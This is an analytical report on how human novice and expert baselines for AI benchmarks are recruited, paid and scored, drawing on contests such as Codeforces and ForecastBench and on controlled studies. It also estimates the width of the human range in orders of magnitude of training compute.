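Two contest entrants with equal ratings are equally likely to finish ahead of each other, and an entrant with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. To rate a model, researchers work out where it would have finished in a real contest, then find the rating that predicts that rank against the contest's human entrants.

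Researchers then convert the rating to a percentile, which again depends on the reference population. AlphaCode reached an estimated rating of 1238 in 2022, and its developers placed it in the top 28% of users active in the previous six months, or at about the 72nd percentile. OpenAI's o1-preview later reached a higher rating, 1258, but OpenAI placed it lower, at the 62nd percentile. Codeforces's users may have changed between the two dates, or the two teams may have counted active users differently.

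Models also compete under slightly different rules from people. Codeforces rewards fast solutions, but a model can work on every problem at once. OpenAI reduced this advantage for its o3 model by giving each solution the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) assumed that models submit within the first minute and gave them no time penalty. OpenAI tested on the hardest contests, in Division 1, which Quan and colleagues excluded because most models couldn't solve even the easiest problems in them.

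In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ranked five recent models against the human entrants in 37 Codeforces contests held from February to September 2025. Of the factors they examined, the contest division had the largest effect on the models' ratings. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, which is for beginners. On OpenAI's conversion from ratings to percentiles, the first rating is close to the 96th percentile and the second is well below the 62nd.

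Reordering a model's failed and successful submissions changed its rating by up to 394 points. Running the same model again on the same contests changed its average rating by up to 349 points. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points.

These figures probably overstate the uncertainty in a carefully measured rating. Zheng and colleagues used only two contests per division for each comparison and, because Codeforces keeps its test cases hidden, judged solutions with ones written by a language model. Averaging over more contests helps, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) averages a model's rating over 51, although the individual results ranged from below 1000 to above 2600. But averaging can't remove the effect of division, because each division has different problems and opponents. Entry rules allow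 only people rated 1900 or above into Division 1 and only those rated 1400 or below into Division 4.

The same uncertainty affects published claims. DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for its R1 model, and a later report gave the same version 1530. On OpenAI's conversion, 2029 is above the 93rd percentile and 1530 is somewhere between the 62nd and 89th. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding how to place a model among the thousands of human entrants on Codeforces, not from having too few of them.

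### A coding agent in a 2016 statistics contest

A contest can also supply experts on a professional task. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) entered OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in a 2016 competition of the American Causal Inference Conference. Contestants had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects and could measure each estimate's error. Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians.

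Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the same instructions and generated 20 programs. Three failed to run. Five others produced wildly wrong estimates, and two of those five programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Eight used an existing software package for a method called causal forests, and their errors were similar to those in the middle of the original field. No program matched the best human entries, and nearly all gave uncertainty ranges that contained the true effect too rarely.

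The human entries were also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.029 in their typical error, but they were not selected in the same way as the Codex programs. Teams chose which entries to submit, and a team whose program crashed would presumably have fixed it or withdrawn, whereas the 20 Codex programs were unfiltered first attempts. Choosing the best of them would put Codex around the middle of the human field, while averaging all of them would put it far below the worst human entry. Perrett and colleagues answer the objection that eight of the programs were competitive by arguing that even the best of them did worse than the best human entries, and that consistency and reliability are part of being an expert.

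Their result is therefore better evidence of the reliability of Codex 5.2, the most advanced model available to them, than of the width of the human range. Nine entries from people who chose to compete are a small sample of statisticians. The contest also had no novices. The organisers added six naive or outdated methods as a low reference point, but experts wrote these programs to perform poorly. They later added nine entries that combined features of the best methods, and an expert baseline that included these would benefit from hindsight.

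### Total scores and individual answers

Exam boards and contest organisers usually publish total scores or ranks, not each person's answers, so a developer can't remove a faulty question from the human score as they can from a model's. They also can't work out how people did on only the questions the model took, so the team that tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced had to assume that the image questions were of average difficulty. The problem is worse for MMLU, because its 87% human score for medicine comes from the real exam, while the models answer free practice questions.

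Codeforces is an exception because it gives each problem a difficulty rating based on how contestants did. As *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains, a contestant whose rating equals a problem's has a 50% chance of solving it in the contest. A developer can therefore use the formula above to estimate how a person with any rating would score on any set of these problems. On a benchmark where every problem is rated 1600, a contestant rated 1200 would solve about 9% and one rated 2000 about 91%.

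This gives a novice and an expert baseline on the same problems without recruiting anyone new, but the labels would still be misleading. By OpenAI's conversion, the person rated 1200 is just below the 62nd percentile of active users. If such a person scores 9% on a benchmark, it can barely distinguish weaker competitors from people who have never written a program.

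## Experiments that change the recruits, the pay or the conditions

A few studies keep the questions the same and change who answers them, what the participants earn or what help they have. These studies come closest to isolating the effect of recruitment, because human scores from two different benchmarks reflect differences in the questions as well as the people. Most of these studies still change several things at once. Researchers can avoid that problem for pay and testing conditions by assigning participants at random, but they can't randomly assign expertise.

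### Students and crowdworkers on the pronoun "they"

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared language models with people on a task that linguists often give to student assistants. Each person read 48 Reddit comments containing "they" or a related form such as "them", and decided whether the word in each comment meant several people, nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Guessing would score about 33%. Hartmann set the correct answers, and a colleague's separate labels agreed closely with them.

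The 73 participants came from three groups. All were women aged 20 to 27, so age and gender can't explain the differences between them.

| Group | People | First language | Pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | Not English | 30 Swiss francs, flat | 80.8% |
| Prolific workers who listed skills in "English language" | 41 | English | £15 an hour | 68.5% |
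| Other Prolific workers | 25 | English | £15 an hour | 69.0% |

The workers who called themselves English-language experts did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects Prolific's category is to blame, because many people who know English well may tick "English language" without having studied linguistics. The study reports no significance test comparing the two groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between groups of this size would have a standard error of about four points, so the self-described experts could still have a true advantage of up to seven points. Even so, a developer who recruits "experts" through a tick-box may get much the same people as one who recruits novices.

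The students' 12-point lead is larger, but less certain than it looks. Hartmann calls the crowdworkers "significantly less accurate", but the test of the difference gives p = 0.104, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence interval for the effect size only just excludes zero. With seven students, one or two unusual people can move the average a long way, and one student scored 95.7%, higher than every language model in the study.

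The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. The students spoke English as a second language, which should have made the task harder. But Hartmann had picked them for their marks, and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. They also worked in a more controlled setting than the anonymous Prolific workers, and used a spreadsheet instead of an online form. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of knowing linguistics from that of closer supervision or greater care.

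The aggregation rule changed the score more than recruitment did. The 41 self-described experts and the seven students averaged about 70%, while a majority vote of the same answers scored 86.2%, 16 points higher. Hartmann also calculated an average of 78.5% for 20 "performance-selected" people. The selection removed anyone who scored below chance on the comments that required reading the surrounding Reddit thread, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Because it was based partly on scores on the same comments, it would have raised the average even if the differences in accuracy were pure luck. It also dropped five of the seven students, although the students as a group had outscored the 20 people it kept.

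Careful recruitment may cost less than it seems. The crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 comments and the students $69, but Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 self-described experts, which raised the cost of usable crowdworker answers to $93 per 100.

### The public and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in forecasting, where researchers can identify skilled people from their track records. *ForecastBench* asked members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments, for the probability of future events. Some of the 200 questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Others came from databases, such as one on whether protests in a country would increase by a given date.

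The measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Recruitment | Prolific and Facebook advertisements | Tournament record |
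| Time | One-hour survey | Nine days |
| Contact with others | None | Shared forecasts and discussion from about halfway |
| Average forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |
| Brier score, database questions | 0.153 | 0.118 |
| Brier score, market questions | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| Brier score, overall | 0.121 | 0.096 |

Each person received 20 of the 200 questions, and Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. The superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the public (p < 0.001), whose median forecast beat theirs only 22% of the time.

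The cause of the lead is less clear. The superforecasters had more skill, but they also had nine days instead of an hour and could read each other's reasoning. Karger and colleagues didn't give ordinary people the same nine days, so their data don't show how much of the 0.025-point gap came from skill and how much from conditions. Other evidence suggests that skill explains a good part of the gap. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as regular forecasters were about events 60 days away.

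ForecastBench also allows a rough estimate of the gap between the two human groups in terms of training compute. Karger and colleagues fitted a line relating models' Brier scores to the logarithm of their estimated training compute, in which scores improve by about 0.028 points per OOM. The gap therefore corresponds to about 0.9 OOMs, or roughly eight times the compute. The line fits loosely, and the 95% interval for superforecaster level alone spans almost 3 OOMs, from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around an estimate of 6.5 × 10²⁶.

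The range is also narrow partly because the public score comes from a crowd's median forecast. Taking the median of 49 forecasts cancels many individual errors, so a typical member of the public almost certainly did worse than 0.121. Measuring the gap between an ordinary person and an individual superforecaster would require individual scores for both.

### Where models stand against each group

In 2024, the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, almost the same as the public's 0.121. Karger and colleagues had helped it by including the prediction markets' forecasts in its prompt. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136.

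Models have since overtaken the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year. At the time, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute expected the best models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

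In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On an early leaderboard of database questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

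"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means the data don't rule out equal accuracy, and noisy data rule out very little. Cassi AI's p-value was 0.41, but the xAI and DeepMind entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are also compatible with a modest human lead. The institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

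The human data in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and today's models answer newer questions, so it has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. It says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes further and compares the contest to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute shares its concern about the age of the data.

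Good Judgment's other criticism concerns market questions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 largely copied market forecasts when it had them. GPT-4.5's predictions correlated with the market's at 0.994, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment suspects that newer entrants do the same with live prices they look up, but offers no direct evidence. If they do, their scores on market questions partly measure the market's accuracy.

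*AIA Forecaster* (2025) avoids the problem of changing questions by testing an AI system on the original 2024 set, and claims that the system matches the superforecasters on it. The set contains 498 forecasts on the 200 questions, because database questions require predictions at several dates. The outcomes were already known when the system was tested, so the reliability of the result depends on how well they were kept from the system.

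Contests in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time need no adjustment or old questions. In one run by the forecasting platform Metaculus (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

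Here too the answer depends on how the organisers combine forecasts. The two teams are about equal, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in another Metaculus contest, which ended in September 2026. The people in that contest chose to enter, while the ten professionals were selected, so the two groups of people aren't interchangeable.

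### Novices with and without language models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same benchmarks to novices with and without access to language models. They wanted to know whether the models let beginners do biology that could be misused.

Novices in this trial were people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, judged by their self-reported backgrounds. Ten people answered the written questions. Most had degrees in subjects such as English, film, psychology or communications, and one was studying psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. All ten had at least some college education, and some participants in the trial had experience of evaluating language models, so they were far from a random sample of the public. But they were much closer to ordinary adults than GPQA's out-of-field PhDs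 were.

The ten alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next, so each person served as their own comparison. In the control condition they could use the internet but no language models, and had to turn off AI summaries in search results. In the other condition they could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate group of 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience took the coding tasks. Each typically did one task, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one condition.

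The main comparison with specialists comes from tests on which the participant must pick every correct statement from a list.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices, internet and language models | Experts, no language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Only the first column can serve as a human novice baseline. The middle column measures people and software together, and using it as the lower end of human skill would put the novices above the experts on either test. Even the novices in the first column weren't strictly unaided, because they could search the web. The trial has no score for novices working from memory, so it can't show how much of the 5.1% came from searching.

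Skill with the tools is a third, separate factor. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could use them scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%, so the novices had access to better answers than they submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, some participants had found questions from that exam online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

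Across all tasks, they report that access to models made novices 4.16 times "more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

The 17-point gap between unaided novices and experts in virology is the more useful number for estimating a human range, but the novice score of 5.1% is uncertain. Sixty virology tasks went to two participants each. If one of each pair worked without models, 5.1% represents about three correct answers out of 60, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. On a hypothetical scaling curve with a guessing floor of 3% and a maximum slope of 10 points per OOM, the human range would be about 6 OOMs wide with a novice score of 5.1% and 1.6 OOMs wide with a score of 14%. A novice score at or below the floor gives no finite width.

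The novices also had more time, up to an hour and a half per question compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts. Extra time seems to have done little for the unaided novices, whose scores barely changed between half-hourly checkpoints. The experts might have gained more from it, in which case their 22.2% score is too low and the human range too narrow. The trial didn't give the experts longer to find out.

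Changing the materials can erase a difference between groups. In one coding task, a long virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all the human participants the published paper that described the method. Those without language models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think that the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. A novice baseline can therefore depend on whether the developers supply the key document, as well as on who the novices are.

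### Paying for correct answers

The novice trial paid its written-task participants $28 an hour with no bonus for good answers, partly to give them little reason to cheat. Other researchers add a bonus to make people try harder. The SuperGLUE pay rates can't show whether a bonus works, because the tasks differed too.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) kept the task the same but changed the pay between two pilots run before the main study. Prolific workers answered MMLU questions, first alone and then with a chatbot. The first pilot paid 100 participants $5 each for about 25 minutes' work. The second paid 60 participants the same $5 plus $0.10 for every correct answer, up to $1.30. The maximum bonus raised the hourly rate from about $12 to about $15.

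Both pilots covered three levels of mathematics, three chatbots and three ways of answering: alone, with the chatbot after a first attempt, and with the chatbot from the start. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 combinations, and the average gain was about three percentage points.

If each combination were an independent coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 8, in either direction, would come up about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker than that because the same person contributes to several combinations. The pilots also ran one after another with different participants, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the bonus. Only nine of the combinations measure unaided people, since the other 18 involve a chatbot's help.

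Chang and colleagues' main study, with 650 participants, suggests how much such scores can vary without any change in treatment. It randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-8B, and also recorded their accuracy on questions they answered alone. The choice of chatbot should hardly affect those answers. Yet on college mathematics, the GPT-4o group got 28% right alone and the Llama group got 40%. On conceptual physics, the figures were 55% and 46%. Since similarly treated groups differed by 12 and 9 points, a three-point gain between two small pilots is weak evidence of a real effect.

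The effect might also have been larger with a larger bonus. Ten cents is a small reward for a hard mathematics problem. Chang and colleagues had looked for signs that the bonus encouraged cheating, found none, and kept it in the main study.

Chang and colleagues' results for people working alone also raise doubts about MMLU's novice baseline, the 34.5% that Mechanical Turk workers scored in 2020. Their Prolific workers scored 78–81% on elementary mathematics, 41–45% on high-school mathematics, 28–40% on college mathematics, 46–55% on conceptual physics and 73–79% on moral scenarios, for a simple average of about 57%. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that the 2020 workers may have been less able, less careful or less motivated than the Prolific workers, though neither study shows which. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only five of MMLU's 57 subjects and Chang and colleagues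 had removed faulty questions.

Psychologists have long studied how pay affects scores on ordinary tests. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and co-authors pooled randomised experiments with about 2,000 participants and found that material rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gains were larger among people who scored low without a reward. Critics later objected that some of the pooled data came from a researcher found to have falsified results, so it is safer to treat 0.64 as an upper limit than as a best estimate. Uri Gneezy and co-authors later offered money to school pupils just before a test. The offer raised scores substantially in the United States but not in Shanghai, where pupils were apparently already trying their hardest.

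These findings suggest that pay matters most for people who have little other reason to try, which describes a crowdworker on a long, tedious benchmark better than an olympiad medallist. Among people who varied as much as the MATH students did, an increase of 0.64 standard deviations would equal about 10 points, or one OOM on a curve that rises 10 points per OOM. The three points in ChatBench would equal 0.3 OOMs on the same curve. Since pay is likely to raise the scores of poorly motivated novices more than those of keen experts, underpaying novices would tend to make the human range look wider than it is.

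### Which effects matter, and what nobody has tested

At 10 points per OOM, an effect has to reach about 10 points to change the width by a full OOM. Access to language models has a much larger effect, at more than 20 points on the virology test. The choice between an average and a majority vote is also large enough, at 16 points on the pronoun task. The 12-point advantage of hand-picked students over crowdworkers would be too, if it held up in a larger sample. The best estimate for small bonuses is well below 10 points, but near the floor of a test, three points can amount to more than an OOM.

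Testing the smaller effects properly would take far more people than developers usually recruit. If participants varied as much as the MATH students did and answered 20 questions each, an experiment would need about 660 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect at the usual significance threshold. A ten-point effect would need about 60 per group. ChatBench's pilots had 160 people in total.

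None of these studies randomly varied specialists' pay, so they provide no comparable evidence on how pay affects experts' performance. Such an experiment is feasible but expensive. If 120 specialists spent half an hour on each of 20 questions, they would work 1,200 hours. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal paid its AI researchers, this would cost about $143,000 before any bonuses. Specialists may already be motivated by professional pride, in which case the experiment would reveal little. They may also stop early on questions that bore them, as other hourly workers might.

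Time is the other untested condition. Researchers could give virologists the hour and a half that the novices had, or give members of the public the superforecasters' nine days and group discussion. The second experiment would be cheap, because it needs no rare experts, and it would show how much of the gap on ForecastBench comes from the forecasters rather than their working conditions.

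## How much training compute each definition implies

The width of the human range, in orders of magnitude of training compute, is the gap between the novice and expert scores divided by the slope of the scaling curve. On GPQA Diamond, the out-of-field PhDs scored 21.9% and the original specialists 81.2%, a gap of 59.3 points. Models gain about 12 points per order of magnitude, according to Epoch AI, so the range spans about 4.94 orders of magnitude. On these figures, a model that matched the specialists would need about 87,000 times the training compute of one that matched the novices.

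The table repeats the calculation for other choices of people. The GPQA Diamond and MATH rows use Epoch AI's slopes, and the MMLU rows use slopes between individual GPT models.

| Benchmark | Who is the novice | Who is the expert | Score gap (points) | Slope (points per OOM) | Width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Out-of-field PhDs, 21.9% | Original specialists, 81.2% | 59.3 | 12 | 4.9 |
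| GPQA Diamond | Out-of-field PhDs, 21.9% | OpenAI's recruits, 69.7% | 47.8 | 12 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Random guessing, 25% | OpenAI's recruits, 69.7% | 44.7 | 12 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Out-of-field PhDs on the larger GPQA collection, 34% | OpenAI's recruits, 69.7% | 35.7 | 12 | 3.0 |
| MATH | PhD student who dislikes mathematics, 40% | Olympiad medallist, 90% | 50 | 17 | 2.9 |
| MATH | Student ambivalent about mathematics, 65% | Olympiad medallist, 90% | 25 | 17 | 1.5 |
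| MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers, 34.5% | Estimate from exam statistics, 89.8% | 55.3 | 15.8 (two sizes of GPT-3) | 3.5 |
| MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers, 34.5% | Estimate from exam statistics, 89.8% | 55.3 | about 22 (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 2.6 |
| MMLU | Prolific workers on five subjects, 57% | Estimate from exam statistics, 89.8% | 32.8 | 23.3 (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 1.4 |

### GPQA Diamond and the chance floor

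Replacing the original specialists with OpenAI's recruits shortens the GPQA Diamond range by about 1 OOM. Replacing the out-of-field PhDs' 21.9% with the 34% that the same kind of people scored on the larger collection shortens it by about 1 more. Together, these changes shorten it from 4.9 to 3.0 OOMs, roughly a ninetyfold difference in compute.

Pairing 34% with 69.7% avoids the selection effect that widened the original gap, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. Diamond may really be harder for outsiders than the larger collection. If so, new out-of-field PhDs would score between 25% and 34% on it, and the width would be between 3.0 and 3.7 OOMs at Epoch AI's slope.

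No amount of training compute meaningfully corresponds to the 21.9% score, because random guessing scores 25% with no training. The straight line doesn't stop at 25%, so extending it backwards from Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still gives about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for a score of 21.9%.

Real models that score below 25% don't follow the trend line. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21% with 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and Yi-1.5-34B scored 6% with 7.3 × 10²³. A 15-point difference at almost the same compute probably comes from a failure to follow the question format. The out-of-field PhDs scored below 25% because the developers had discarded many of the questions the PhDs got right. Matching a person to a model at 21.9% would therefore treat the effect of question selection as equivalent to a formatting problem.

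Using 25% as the novice score is better, but it doesn't identify a single amount of training compute either, because any model too small to have learned the material scores about 25%. GPT-3's three smaller versions show this on MMLU, which also has four options per question. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists training compute of 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest of the three and 2.3 × 10²² for the largest. From smallest to largest, they scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, despite the nearly fivefold increase in compute.

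The larger versions may still have been better in ways the score didn't show. On six other tasks, Wei and colleagues found that models put steadily more probability on the right answer as compute grew, even while their accuracy stayed close to chance. The 3.7 OOMs in the table are therefore measured from the point where the straight line rises above the floor, not from the performance of any identifiable group of people.

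The expert score of 69.7% also lies outside the range of the data. At 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, a model would need about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach it, or 37 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% in September 2024, but much of its score came from reasoning training.

### MATH and the choice of student

On MATH, where the expert is the olympiad medallist, the width is (90 − 40) ÷ 17 = 2.9 OOMs if the novice is the PhD student. It halves to (90 − 65) ÷ 17 = 1.5 OOMs if the novice is the ambivalent student.

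Both results combine human scores from all five difficulty levels with a slope for Level 5 alone. At 17 points per OOM, each extra 10 points between the PhD student and the medallist adds 0.6 OOMs. If they would have scored 20% and 85% on Level 5, for instance, the width would be 65 ÷ 17 = 3.8 OOMs. No one has published their scores by level, so the correction can't be calculated.

Using a slope from the wrong part of the curve causes a much larger error. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 5.4% on MATH with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, as the MATH paper also forecast. That is some 26 orders of magnitude more than the largest GPT-2.

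If the training data stay the same, compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so the slope of 1.28 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of parameters can also be used for compute. The distance from the PhD student to the medallist would then be 50 ÷ 1.28 = 39 OOMs instead of 2.9, for the same two people and scores. All the GPT-2 models were on the nearly flat bottom of the curve, where the slope is a poor guide to how fast scores rise later.

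### What a 20-problem score is worth in compute

Luck with the problems alone makes the MATH widths uncertain. A person who answers 40% of 20 problems correctly has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) = 0.11, or 11 points

and 11 ÷ 17 = 0.6 OOMs. The medallist's 90% has a standard error of 6.7 points, or 0.4 OOMs. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(11.0² + 6.7²) = 12.8 points, or about 0.8 OOMs. The 95% interval around the width of 2.9 OOMs then runs from about 1.5 to 4.4. The two students probably had the same problems, so the true interval may be a little narrower.

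This interval only describes the distance between these two people. A range from a typical doctoral student to a typical medallist must also account for differences between people. Including the spread of ability among the six students raises one student's standard error from 11 points to about 19, or 1.1 OOMs on Epoch AI's MATH slope. Giving the same student all 5,000 test problems would reduce it only to 0.9 OOMs.

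Adding students reduces the error much more. Ten students with 20 problems each would bring it down to about 0.4 OOMs, and about 21 students would bring it to a quarter of an OOM. These figures cover only the novice end. A benchmark with a flatter slope needs more people, because each point of error corresponds to a larger difference in compute. At GPQA Diamond's 12 points per OOM and the same spread of ability, it would take about 41 people to bring the error to a quarter of an OOM.

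### Reading the MMLU crossings off GPT-3 and GPT-4

On MMLU, GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored close enough to the two human scores for an analyst to estimate directly how much training compute it takes to match each one. The estimate requires a score and a compute figure for each model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion training tokens and by 6 to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version. This calculation leaves out the attention operations, which typically use less than 10% of the total.

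Hendrycks and colleagues report MMLU scores of 26.0% for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 43.9% for the largest version. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4%, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute between the two sizes of GPT-3 | log₁₀(3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 2.31 × 10²²) | 1.13 OOMs |
| Slope between them | (43.9 − 26.0) ÷ 1.13 | 15.8 points per OOM |
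| Where the curve crosses 34.5% | (34.5 − 26.0) ÷ 15.8 = 0.54 OOMs above the smaller GPT-3 | 8.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute between the largest GPT-3 and GPT-4 | log₁₀(2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³) | 1.825 OOMs |
| Slope between them | (86.4 − 43.9) ÷ 1.825 | 23.3 points per OOM |
| Where the curve crosses 89.8% | (89.8 − 86.4) ÷ 23.3 = 0.15 OOMs above GPT-4 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Width | log₁₀(2.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.0 × 10²²) | 2.6 OOMs |

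Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same steps give a width of 2.1 OOMs at the low end and 2.9 OOMs at the high end.

A larger problem is that OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3, and better algorithms and data in between make the line too steep and the width too narrow. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, so 2.8 years of progress are worth about 2.2 OOMs. With GPT-3's methods, a model would then have needed 2.2 OOMs more compute than GPT-4's line suggests, and the width would be 4.8 OOMs. Their range for the yearly rate is from no improvement to fiftyfold, so the width could be from 2.6 to 7.4 OOMs.

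Using only the two sizes of GPT-3 removes most of this bias, since OpenAI trained them in the same way. Their slope of 15.8 points per OOM gives a width of 55.3 ÷ 15.8 = 3.5 OOMs. But this requires extrapolating the line 46 points above the largest GPT-3's score, and the line starts from a model that scored barely above chance.

The GPT-3 slope also depends on the worked examples, up to five, that Hendrycks and colleagues put before each question. Without them, the largest GPT-3 scored 37.7% and the smaller versions about 25%, so the slope falls to about 11.2 points per OOM and the width rises to 4.9 OOMs. The slope also varies by subject. With examples, GPT-3's gain between its two largest sizes was 24.8 points in the social sciences and 12.4 in science and mathematics. Applying the slopes from those gains to the overall human scores would give widths of 2.5 and 5.1 OOMs. A proper calculation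 would need the crowdworkers' scores by subject, which the MMLU paper doesn't include.

Training method already made a large difference in 2020. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on Google's T5, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues put the training compute of the 11-billion-parameter T5 at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the largest GPT-3's. On GPT-3's trend line, a model would need about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to score 48.9%, or 20 times as much as T5. The T5 figure excludes the compute that UnifiedQA's developers spent on further training. Even so, taking the novice crossing from UnifiedQA and the expert crossing from GPT-4 would give a much wider range than using GPT-3 and GPT-4.

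The width also depends on who counts as a novice. The Prolific workers in the *ChatBench* experiment averaged about 57% answering alone. If they were the novices, the curve would cross their score at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the width would shrink from 2.6 to 1.4 OOMs. The five subjects they were tested on may have been easier than the other 52, so 1.4 is probably too low.

### From a straight line to an S-curve

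An S-curve and a straight line based on the same data give different widths for the novice-to-expert gap in training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the steepness of the S-curve, *a*, has to be derived from Epoch AI's estimate of 12 percentage points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, and there are two reasonable ways to do this.

Epoch AI measured the slope of 12 points per OOM on models that mostly scored between 30% and 51%, well below the steepest part of the curve. At that slope, those 21 points take 1.75 OOMs. The corrected log-odds *L* rise from −2.64 to −0.63 over the same distance, so *a* = 2.01 ÷ 1.75 = 1.15. Treating 12 points per OOM as the curve's steepest slope would instead give 75 × *a* ÷ 4 = 12, where 75 is the number of points between the 25% floor and 100%, and so *a* = 0.64.

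| Novice score | Expert score | Width, straight line | Width, S-curve with *a* = 0.64 | Width, S-curve with *a* = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 69.7% | 3.6 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs | 4.1 OOMs |
| 30% | 69.7% | 3.3 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs |
| 34% | 69.7% | 3.0 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs |
| 34% | 81.2% | 3.9 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |

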